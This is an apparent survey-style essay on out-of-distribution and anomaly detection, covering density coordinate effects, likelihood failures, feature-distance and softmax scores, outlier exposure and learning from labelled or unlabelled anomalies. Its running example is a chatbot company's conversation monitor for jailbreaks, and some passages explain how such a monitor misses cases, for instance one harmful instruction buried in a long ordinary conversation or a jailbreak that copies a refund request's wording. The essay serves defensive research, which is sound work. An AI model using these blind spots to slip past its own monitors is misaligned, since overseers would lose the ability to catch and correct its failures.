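Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 1 metre, and the edge length x has probability density 2x, so large cubes are more common than small ones. An inspector could just as well record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³. The formula gives densities of 2x/2x = 1 for the area and 2x/3x² = 2/(3x) for the volume. If the inspector flags the 5% of cubes with the lowest probability density, the results are as follows.

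| Quantity recorded | Density at a 20 cm edge | Density at an 80 cm edge | Cubes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0.4 | 1.6 | Edges under 22 cm |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | No basis for a choice |
| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 | Edges over 97 cm |

The cubes are the same in every row, and each quantity can be calculated from the others. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result whichever quantity it measures, just as a perfect classifier would give an object the same label whatever the file format.

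They also prove that, for practically any ranking of inputs a designer might want, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which ranking by density gives that order. The change need only stretch one coordinate. Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. The problem therefore also affects detectors that convert the data into a standard bell-shaped distribution (a Gaussian) on the theory that its unusual regions are known.

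People rarely distort data to fool a detector, but cameras, image processing and neural networks all transform data in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. The formula does not apply to text, which is made of discrete units, but a model of text still depends on a similar choice about what counts as a single item. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of such a choice with an example of animal breeds. If half of a collection is dogs of 1,000 breeds and half is cats of 10 breeds, a model of breed frequencies makes a typical dog 100 times less probable than a typical cat, while a model that records only the species makes them equally probable.

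One remedy is to divide p by a second density q, a background distribution that represents a guess at how abnormal inputs are distributed. A change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, so p/q stays the same. If the background is uniform in edge length, the ratio for the cubes is 2x whichever quantity the inspector records, and the detector always flags small cubes. If the background is uniform in volume, the ratio is 2/(3x) and the detector always flags large ones. The result therefore depends on the designer's stated assumption about anomalies instead of on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh regard this as an improvement because the assumption is explicit.

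Zhang and colleagues reply that the reordering cannot affect inputs that the normal source never produces. Such inputs have zero density in any coordinates, so they always rank below normal inputs. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the normal density is positive everywhere, and point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make it so. The reply is correct if the normal and anomalous distributions have disjoint supports, but it helps a real detector only if the model has learned where the normal density is zero.

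### House numbers that scored as more normal than the training data

Density models can fail badly on an apparently easy test. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the image generator Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean more likely images. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have done worse than chance.

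The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and new pictures of clothing 2.958. Two other types of generator also failed. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and neither did stopping training early. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of any tested, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the failure on house numbers.

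Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the spread of pixel values. In one dimension, if the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, data with mean 0 and variance v have an average log density of −½ log(2π) − v/2, which increases as v shrinks. Data with a variance of 0.8 therefore get a higher average log density than data from the model's own distribution. The difference is 0.1 per dimension, which adds up to about 307 over 3,072 independent dimensions, a factor of e^307 in density.

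House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and vary less around them. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers approximated the gap in average log-likelihood as

(12.3a² + 6.5b² + 14.5c²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the differences in pixel variance between the two datasets, one for each colour channel. The values a, b and c depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of its internal distribution. Since squares cannot be negative, the approximation predicts that house numbers will be at least as likely as CIFAR-10 images, whatever the trained weights are. The approximation is crude and covers only this simplified type of model, but it also correctly predicted that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, would raise the likelihood of both datasets.

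### Typical sets or estimation error

The variance argument describes how the models behave, but it doesn't show whether the densities they assign are wrong. Images of house numbers may have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, yet never turn up because they occupy so little of the space.

Choi and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions. Its density is e^392 times as high at the centre as at a distance of √784 = 28, yet nearly all samples lie at about that distance because there is far more volume there than near the centre. The typical set of a distribution is, roughly, the region where −log p(x) is close to its average value. On this explanation, a detector should flag inputs outside the typical set, including those whose density is too high. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang,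 Dai and colleagues (2020) proposed a new test based on similar reasoning. They took its success as a sign that the failure of likelihood tests does not necessarily mean a generative model is miscalibrated.

Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models are wrong, since they doubt that the true source of CIFAR-10 could ever produce a house number. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For example, if each digit in a long sequence is independently 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, typical sequences contain about 75% ones. The all-ones sequence is not typical, although it is more probable than any other single sequence. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence would give a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, so smallness and high probability give no reason to prefer the original.

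Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on what the detector measures. In the Gaussian example, the centre is atypical because its length is 0 rather than 28. If the detector instead measures the average of the 784 coordinates, which is within a few hundredths of 0 for most samples, the centre looks typical. A point with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical length of exactly 28, but its average of 1 is 28 standard deviations above the expected 0.

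Estimation error could explain the failures even in models that generate good images. There are far more textured pictures than smooth ones, since the first pixel of a single-colour picture determines all the others. If house numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 images, there may be far fewer of them. The example from Zhang and colleagues has such an imbalance, with a million normal inputs and 10,000 abnormal ones, and misplacing 1% of the probability was enough to reverse the ranking. Such an error would barely change the usual measures of a generator's quality. In the example, it lowers the average log-likelihood of normal data only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 abnormal inputs, a smaller error is enough, and the average falls only to −13.8156.

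They also trained a model directly to assign low likelihoods to the abnormal images, and it did so while keeping high likelihoods for normal ones. This type of model can therefore represent a better solution, but ordinary training does not find it. Another group replaced their model's convolutional layers, which are designed for images, with general-purpose ones. The model then did better on the troublesome pairs of datasets but modelled the normal data less well.

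Choi and colleagues presented their results as a puzzle, but these also seem to favour estimation error. They trained five Glow models and scored each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the log-likelihood across the models. By their own argument, this score should not detect atypical images, because it is highest at the centre of a Gaussian. Yet it separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 better than a baseline that tested typicality directly. The baseline assumed that Glow places normal images at a distance of about 55.4 from the centre of its internal space, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, house numbers and celebrity faces all fell between 42 and 54. The models were therefore inaccurate even on normal images, and their likelihoods varied more on the two abnormal datasets. Typicality tests succeed on some benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a test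 for unusually high likelihoods would also compensate for a model's errors.

Better density estimation does not always improve detection, since the undertrained copy of Glow detected faces better than the original did. Li and colleagues give a simpler case, in which normal data have mean 0, abnormal data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model with the correct mean ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean far below 0 makes it fit the normal data terribly, but it then ranks the largest inputs as the most abnormal, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. They also tested a more recent image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet. It detected plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

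### Distance in feature space

Instead of working with pixels, many detectors use the features of a neural network, the list of numbers that it computes from an input before choosing a label. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

score(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

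Here e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is its average for training examples of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around these averages. The score measures how far the features are from those seen in training. If two features vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10. Researchers also apply the score to language-model conversations.

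The network learns these features to tell the training classes apart, and it may discard everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the training task did not reward distinguishing them.

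They then examined four larger networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using three abnormal datasets: iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD, whose images show objects outside the 1,000 classes. For each pairing of network and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both normal and abnormal images and was tested on new ones. A real detector would not have abnormal examples to learn from. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder datasets, and they call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error that no feature-based method could avoid. That claim is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. The oracle is still a reasonable rough guide to what the features contain.

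The Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. The researchers used the normal and abnormal images together to find the main directions in which the features varied, and kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle.

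But the best directions differed between abnormal datasets. For one of the transformers, keeping 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but significantly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. The chatbot company would face the same problem if it used its 200 jailbreaks to choose which features its monitor should measure. Recall for similar jailbreaks would probably rise, but the company might discard features that would have revealed some other failure.

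The covariance matrix does not solve this problem, because it describes how normal data vary but does not show which differences matter. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all features alike. The model then described normal ImageNet features less accurately, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### Uncertainty about known labels

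The score that Hendrycks and Gimpel used in 2016, the classifier's highest probability, needs no model of the features. For each class c the network computes a number z_c, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any known label. It measures how sure the classifier is about which label to choose, assuming that one of them is right. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from measuring whether the input came from another source, and they show that a classifier can be sure about an input from another source and unsure about one from the training source.

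Normal inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label would be correct, and classifiers are less sure about them. Comparing only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD gave an AUROC of around 0.6.

Abnormal inputs can also produce confident predictions. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were so confident about striped textures that scores based on their logits did no better than chance at detecting them. Across 14 networks and three abnormal datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of abnormal ones.

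They found similar problems with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs also accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than random guessing. For pairs based on questions and Wikipedia text, it accepted 83% to 88% according to the table of results, but more than 92% according to the main text. The SNLI result is less worrying if the detector is meant to catch errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may well have judged many of the pairs correctly.

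Some researchers hope to do better by measuring epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. For example, they might train several networks and flag inputs on which their predictions differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the developer collects more normal data, even though abnormal inputs remain just as abnormal. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse. But they varied only the network's last layer. A more flexible model might remain uncertain about inputs far from its training data even after it had learned the right answers for normal ones.

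### Absence of familiar features

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An input with logits of 12, 4 and 3 and another with logits of 3, −5 and −6 both get a highest probability of about 99.95%. A detector that uses the largest logit instead would treat the second input as more unusual. Such detectors often do well on benchmarks, and *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation.

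They propose that such detectors succeed by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on cats and trucks has learned to respond to fur, ears and wheels. A picture of a jellyfish produces few strong responses, so all the logits are low and the detector flags the picture, even if nothing in the network represents a jellyfish.

The hypothesis predicts that the detector will accept a picture of a jellyfish next to a cat, because the cat produces the usual strong responses. Dietterich and Guyer support their account with published results and their own experiments, and they discuss whether any detector that relies on learned features must have this weakness. The dogs that looked like cats also fit the account, because a dog has most of the features the network uses to recognise a cat. For the chatbot monitor, the equivalent of the jellyfish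 and the cat would be a long, ordinary conversation about a refund with one harmful instruction in the middle. Scoring each message separately might work better, but the monitor could then miss a failure that only shows over several messages.

### Larger models and combined scores

Networks trained on more varied data learn more features, and Li and colleagues found that this improves detection, but slowly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, a detector using the maximum softmax probability accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with an ordinary network (ResNet-50) and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on an internet-scale image collection. Using DINOv2's largest logit instead reduced this to 45%. Even with DINOv2, the oracle's shortfall was more than 5%, and the best of six standard scores did worse still.

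Pretraining may improve detection partly because the pretraining data includes the supposedly unknown objects. Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, with almost no change in accuracy on the original classes. But those images come from ImageNet-21K, so the results are weak evidence about detecting kinds of input that are missing from the pretraining data.

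Another option is to combine scores. When Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability, some networks detected textures better, but the combination had no clear advantage on the other two datasets. If normal and abnormal inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, because the network computes logits from features.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accept much of this criticism and propose measuring more things. An adversarial image, altered slightly to fool a classifier, looks almost identical to the original but causes very different activity inside the network. Adding a few black pixels can change an image obviously but barely alter the network's features. Zhang and colleagues showed that every score performs at chance on some abnormal source. Jaziri and colleagues extend this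 result by showing that two different abnormal sources can have the same distribution of scores as each other and as the normal data. Their method adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and records several measures of similarity at different stages. On their benchmarks, it detected abnormal inputs about as well as the best existing methods or better, and it could also tell different kinds apart.

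Several measurements can reveal differences that a single one hides, so a company could reasonably use both a text-based and a feature-based score. But if the measurements together discard some information, the detector could still, in theory, miss inputs that differ from normal ones only in that information.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. If a share π of inputs comes from an abnormal source with density q, Bayes' rule gives this probability as

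πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

This is the right quantity to estimate, and it does not change with the coordinates. But it requires values for π and q, so the designer must again make assumptions about unforeseen inputs.

### Guaranteed low confidence far from the training data

Designers can at least guarantee that a classifier will not be confident about inputs sufficiently far from its training data. Ordinary networks become highly confident about such inputs. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes its logits by a linear formula in each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line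 eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the fastest-rising one grows without limit. If two logits grow as 2t and t, the higher probability is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 73% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 10. The paper proves that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, under a mild condition that rules out classes with identical formulas.

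Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the model to prevent this. They combined the network's probabilities g_c(x) with a uniform guess over the K classes:

p(c | x) = w(x)g_c(x) + (1 − w(x))/K.

With equal prior weights, w(x) = p_in(x)/(p_in(x) + p_out(x)), where p_in and p_out are simple density models of the normal images and of a broad collection of other images. Both models are built from Gaussians so that p_in falls faster than p_out with distance. Far from the training data, w(x) therefore approaches zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the network computes. With ten classes, if p_out is 99 times p_in, w is 0.01 and no class can get more than 0.01 + 0.99/10 = 10.9%. A limit can also be calculated for all inputs within a certain distance of a given noise image, which certifies that none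 of them would receive high confidence.

This guarantee holds for unforeseen inputs as long as they are far from the training data by the designer's chosen measure of distance. Meinke and Hein measured distance between pixel values, with a correction for how images usually vary. The choice of measure matters because plain pixel distance can be larger for a change in brightness than for a change of object. In a 32 by 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, raising every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5. Changing the 192 values in an 8 by 8 patch by 0.3 each moves it only 0.3 × √192 = 4.2, even if the patch now shows a different object. No two valid images of this size can be more than √3,072 = 55.4 apart. Random noise may be far enough from the training data for the guarantee to apply, but images of house numbers may not be, because their averages are similar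 to those of the training data and their variance is smaller.

The designer could measure distance between features instead, but in the feature space of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a dog is about as close to the training data as a cat is. The designer of a conversation monitor faces the same choice. A refund request translated into Swahili is far from the English original if the monitor compares words, but close if it compares meanings. A jailbreak that imitates the wording of a refund request could be close to a real request in wording but far from it in meaning.

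## Choosing the examples the detector learns from

After deciding what to measure, the company has to choose the data its monitor learns from. It could use ordinary conversations alone, or add its 200 jailbreaks, a large and varied collection of other text, or the unlabelled conversations that arrive every day. Each choice depends on an assumption about future anomalies.

| Examples added to the normal data | Assumption about future anomalies |
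|---|---|
| None | They are spread evenly over some space, and so fall mostly where normal data are sparse |
| Labelled known anomalies | They differ from normal data in the same ways as the known ones |
| A broad set of auxiliary outliers | They differ from normal data in the same ways as something in the set |
| Unlabelled data from use | They are of the kinds already arriving |

### Normal data only

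*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that a detector that flags inputs of low density makes assumptions about anomalies even if it learns from normal data alone. Such a detector solves the same problem as a classifier that separates normal data from a second source, the reference distribution µ.

Their argument is short. Let h(x) be the density of normal data relative to µ, so that h(x) = 3 means that x is three times as common in normal data as under µ. The detector accepts x if h(x) is above some level ρ. Now imagine a mixture in which a share s of inputs is normal and the rest come from µ. By Bayes' rule,

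P(normal | x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s).

The classifier with the fewest errors accepts x when this probability exceeds one half, that is, when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If s = 1/(1 + ρ), the right-hand side equals ρ, and the classifier accepts exactly the same inputs as the density detector.

If ρ = 0.25, for example, then s = 0.8, and someone who flags every input with a density below 0.25 is acting as if 20% of inputs were anomalies drawn from µ. An input with a density of 0.2 would then have a 0.16/0.36 = 44% chance of being normal, so it is better to flag it. Steinwart and colleagues conclude that µ and ρ together make up a model of anomalies, even if the developer doesn't think of them that way. They add that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take µ to be uniform.

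A uniform reference is a strange choice for text. Among texts of a fixed length, a monitor that flags high perplexity accepts the same texts as the best classifier for separating ordinary conversations from strings of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The monitor may catch other things too, but nobody expects a chatbot's failures to look like random strings. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, note that density detectors are optimal when anomalies are uniform over the region that normal data occupy, but can perform arbitrarily badly when anomalies overlap heavily with normal data and are far from uniform.

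The result justifies the old trick of training an ordinary classifier to separate normal data from artificial anomalies, provided that developers generate the anomalies from the intended µ and weight the two classes correctly. It also lets developers compare detectors without any real anomalies, by scoring each detector as the share of normal inputs it accepts minus ρ times the share of reference inputs it accepts. With ρ = 0.25, a detector that accepts 99% of normal inputs and 30% of reference inputs scores 0.99 − 0.075 = 0.915. A second detector that accepts 95% and 10% scores higher, at 0.925. But if, under a different reference, the first detector accepted 10% of reference inputs and the second accepted 30%, the first would score higher, at 0.965 against 0.875.

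Developers who distrust the uniform reference can supply their own. In *Relative Novelty Detection*, Smola, Song and Teo (2009) designed a method that takes the reference as a sample of data instead of a formula. Known anomalies are an obvious source for that sample.

### Labelled examples of known anomalies

Suppose a monitor measures two features of each conversation. In ordinary conversations, both vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a known kind of jailbreak, the first feature averages 4 instead. A detector trained only on ordinary conversations might flag any point more than 3.03 from the centre, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. The most powerful test for the known jailbreak, at the same false positive rate, flags conversations whose first feature exceeds 2.33 and ignores the second feature, which doesn't help distinguish the jailbreak from ordinary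 conversations.

| Kind of anomaly | Recall, normal data only | Recall, trained on the known jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First feature averages 4 (the known jailbreak) | 87% | 95% |
| Second feature averages 4 | 87% | 1% |
| First feature averages −4 | 87% | Almost 0% |

Training on the labelled jailbreaks raises recall for that kind of anomaly but nearly eliminates it for the other two. The trained detector scores an anomaly that differs only in the second feature as normal, and it scores one that shifts the first feature in the opposite direction from the jailbreaks as even more normal than an ordinary conversation.

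Using labels becomes more tempting as the number of features grows. With 100 features instead of two, the distance detector's recall would fall to about 12%, because ordinary variation in 99 of them would mask the shift in the other one. The trained detector would still catch 95% of the known jailbreaks.

Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, tested how often this happens with real data, using photographs of factory products, medical images and pictures taken by Mars rovers. They call anomalies of a kind seen in training "gray swans" and anomalies of an unseen kind "black swans". Their baseline, KDAD, learns from normal images only. They compared it with several detectors, including DevNet, that also learn from one or ten labelled anomalies.

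One experiment used labelled anomalies drawn at random from all kinds in the dataset. A harder one used labelled anomalies of a single kind and tested only on the other kinds, which was possible for six datasets. The table gives AUROCs, and the KDAD figures come from the harder experiment.

| Images | KDAD, normal data only | DevNet, ten anomalies of mixed kinds | DevNet, ten anomalies of one kind, tested on the others |
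|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.867 | 0.847 |
| Metal nuts | 0.734 | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| Fabric (AITEX) | 0.580 | 0.887 | 0.683 |
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.702 |
| Mars (Mastcam) | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.588 |
| Digestive tract (Hyper-Kvasir) | 0.403 | 0.829 | 0.822 |

Training on ten anomalies of mixed kinds improved detection on every dataset. When all ten were of one kind, DevNet's performance dropped slightly on carpets, metal nuts and the digestive tract, but sharply on the other three datasets. On solar cells and Mars photographs, it did worse than the detector trained without anomalies. With only one labelled example, it also did slightly worse than that detector on carpets.

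In the harder test run by Ding and colleagues, only one of the four existing methods trailed KDAD on more than half of the datasets, and only when it had a single labelled example. Ding and colleagues overstate this weakness when they write that existing supervised detectors fall behind KDAD on most of the datasets. Learning from one kind of defect often improved the detection of others.

Whether DevNet or KDAD is better at finding a new kind of anomaly can depend on which kind the developer already has examples of. The solar-cell dataset has two kinds of anomaly. When DevNet learned from ten examples of one kind and had to find the other, its AUROC was 0.599, against 0.796 for KDAD. With the two kinds swapped, DevNet got 0.804 and KDAD 0.679. A developer with examples of only one kind could not tell which of these situations applied.

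The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of labels, because KDAD needs its own network architecture. The results are also AUROCs, not recall at a chosen threshold.

Ding and colleagues propose DRA, a detector that learns from several kinds of example. One part of the network learns from the labelled anomalies. Another learns from artificial ones, usually made by cutting a rectangle out of a normal image, altering its colours and pasting it elsewhere. A third uses the difference between an image's features and the average features of five normal images, and a fourth learns what normal images have in common. The final score adds the first three outputs and subtracts the last. With ten labelled anomalies of a single kind, DRA beat KDAD on all six datasets in the harder test. With only one, it beat KDAD on five.

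The company could get some of the same benefit by running two detectors side by side. In the example with two features, it could set the distance detector and the jailbreak detector to a false positive rate of 0.5% each and raise an alarm if either fires. The combined false positive rate is then at most 1%. Recall is at least 92% for the known jailbreak and at least 81% for an equally large shift in any other direction. This lowers recall by a few percentage points on each kind, which seems worthwhile to avoid missing most kinds altogether. With 100 features, though, the distance detector would add little protection.

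Adding artificial anomalies to a version of DRA that learned only from labelled anomalies improved most results, but it made detection worse on the digestive-tract images in the harder test. For medical datasets, the artificial anomalies were images from another medical collection, and the researchers suspect that these differed too much from the real anomalies.

### A broad set of auxiliary outliers

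If training on one kind of anomaly is too narrow, a developer can try a large and varied collection, hoping that something in it resembles the anomalies that turn up later. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this method, called outlier exposure, in 2018. They trained image classifiers on a large, diverse set of real images that did not overlap with the abnormal images in the test.

The method changes how a classifier learns. Ordinary training rewards it for giving a high probability to the correct label y of a normal input x. Outlier exposure adds a penalty for being confident about an auxiliary outlier x′:

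loss = average of −log p(y | x) + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x′).

Here K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, that minimum is ln 10 = 2.30. If the classifier gives one class 91% and the other nine 1% each, the penalty is 4.15. After training, the developer can use the maximum softmax probability as before, and the outliers should score as more abnormal.

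A recent comparison shows that the approach still works on the small images for which researchers first developed such methods. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine methods that use auxiliary outliers, including the one it proposes, and nine that do not. The table shows average recall over several abnormal datasets at a false positive rate of 5%.

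| Method | Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 48% | 25% |
| Mahalanobis++ (a variant of the Mahalanobis score) | No | 80% | 50% |
| Original outlier exposure | Yes | 86% | 38% |
| Best of the seven later methods | Yes | 91% | 44% |
| RecOE (Shen and colleagues) | Yes | 96% | 64% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure nearly doubled recall for the same score. On ImageNet-1K it helped much less, and Mahalanobis++ beat every method that used outliers except the new one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the methods without outliers used a network that classified 69% of normal images correctly, while the others used networks that classified 73% to 76% correctly.

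RecOE learns two small sets of directions in the network's feature space, one that describes the normal images well and one that does the same for the outliers. An input is suspicious if the outlier directions reconstruct its features better than the normal ones. Most of the gain came from abnormal images that resemble normal ones, where RecOE's recall was 59%, compared with 29% for Mahalanobis++. For images that were obviously different, Mahalanobis++ had slightly higher recall, at 72% compared with 69%.

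The auxiliary images for ImageNet-1K came from ImageNet-21K, which covers a very wide range of objects. Shen and colleagues also tried a narrower split, using 100 ImageNet-1K classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers. In that test, RecOE had higher recall than the original method at a 5% false positive rate (36% against 31%) but lower AUROC (0.81 against 0.86). Its clear advantage in the main experiment therefore depended at least partly on the data.

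*How well the outliers must match.* Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with unfamiliar classes but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the natural photographs in the auxiliary set. They also tested a simpler method, which gives the classifier one extra class for everything abnormal. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

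The same method worked almost perfectly in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026). The normal data were photographs of apple leaves in five categories, and the extra class consisted of 1,600 varied images from ImageNet-O. The AUROC was at least 0.999 in tests on cars, textures and flowers. Shah describes this as a rough upper limit, for a developer who knows the abnormal distribution in advance. But none of the test images came from ImageNet-O, so the network must have generalised. Two differences from the porcupine experiment probably matter. The outliers were far more varied, and the normal data were so narrow that a network could succeed by learning what an apple leaf looks like. A chatbot that discusses anything its customers bring up has much broader normal data.

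Shah's results also show that the loss function can matter as much as the outliers. With the same 1,600 images, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for flowers from 0.415 to 0.826, and energy fine-tuning raised it to 0.952. Energy fine-tuning trains the network to make the energy, −log Σ_c exp(z_c), low for leaves and high for outliers. The z_c are the network's logits, and the energy is low when at least one of them is high. Accuracy on the leaves fell from 93.4% to 92.3%.

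*Generated outliers.* Developers can now generate outliers instead of finding them. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for a list of objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to add them to photographs taken from cars. Another model checked whether each object had appeared and drew a box around it. The researchers then trained an object detector, which has to locate things as well as name them, with an extra class for the unusual objects. The table compares this detector with one trained only on ordinary street objects.

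| Test set | Recall, ordinary objects only | False alarms | Recall, with generated outliers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 144 | 85.2% | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 3,932 | 64.6% | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 6,772 | 57.3% | 1,222 |

RoadObstacle contains small, isolated objects on the road, like those the researchers had painted into the training images. RoadAnomaly consists of photographs from the web, with unfamiliar viewpoints and flocks of sheep, whereas no training image had more than three outliers. On RoadAnomaly, the generated outliers did not raise recall, but they removed more than four fifths of the false alarms. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that outlier exposure works less well when the training outliers do not resemble the test anomalies. They also found that accurate boxes mattered more than the number of outliers or what they depicted,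 so the training outliers need not be the same type of object as the test anomalies.

A company could produce outliers for its chatbot in the same way, by using a language model to generate strange conversations. This would be cheap and might well cover more than its staff could think of. But the monitor would still learn only from the kinds of failure that the language model could generate.

*Loss of accuracy.* Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a large range of inputs, including some it might otherwise have handled correctly. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without, and tested both on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on these images by over 10%.

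Developers who test only on images like the training data could easily overlook this loss of robustness, because they might see almost no drop in accuracy. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, the original method lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images only from 94.8% to 94.5%, although Li and colleagues report significant harm to ordinary accuracy as well. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what should happen to an unfamiliar but harmless input. If a person reviews every alarm, a false alarm about a blurred photograph wastes a little of their time. But if the classifier has to keep working in new conditions, it has lost some of the robustness it needs. One way to avoid this is to train a separate network for detection and leave the classifier unchanged.

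### Unlabelled data from use

The million conversations that arrive each day are one more source of examples for the company, and the only one that contains the anomalies the monitor will meet. Some of these conversations have gone wrong, but nobody has marked which ones. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, showed that such data can be very useful even without labels, and Blanchard and colleagues developed the argument in full the following year.

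Their method needs a clean sample of normal data and an unlabelled sample that may contain anomalies. The developer trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as if every unlabelled conversation were abnormal. Most of these labels are wrong, but the errors turn out not to matter. Let p be the density of normal data, q the density of anomalies and π the share of anomalies in the unlabelled sample. The unlabelled density is then (1 − π)p + πq. Dividing by p gives

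unlabelled density / normal density = (1 − π) + π × q(x)/p(x).

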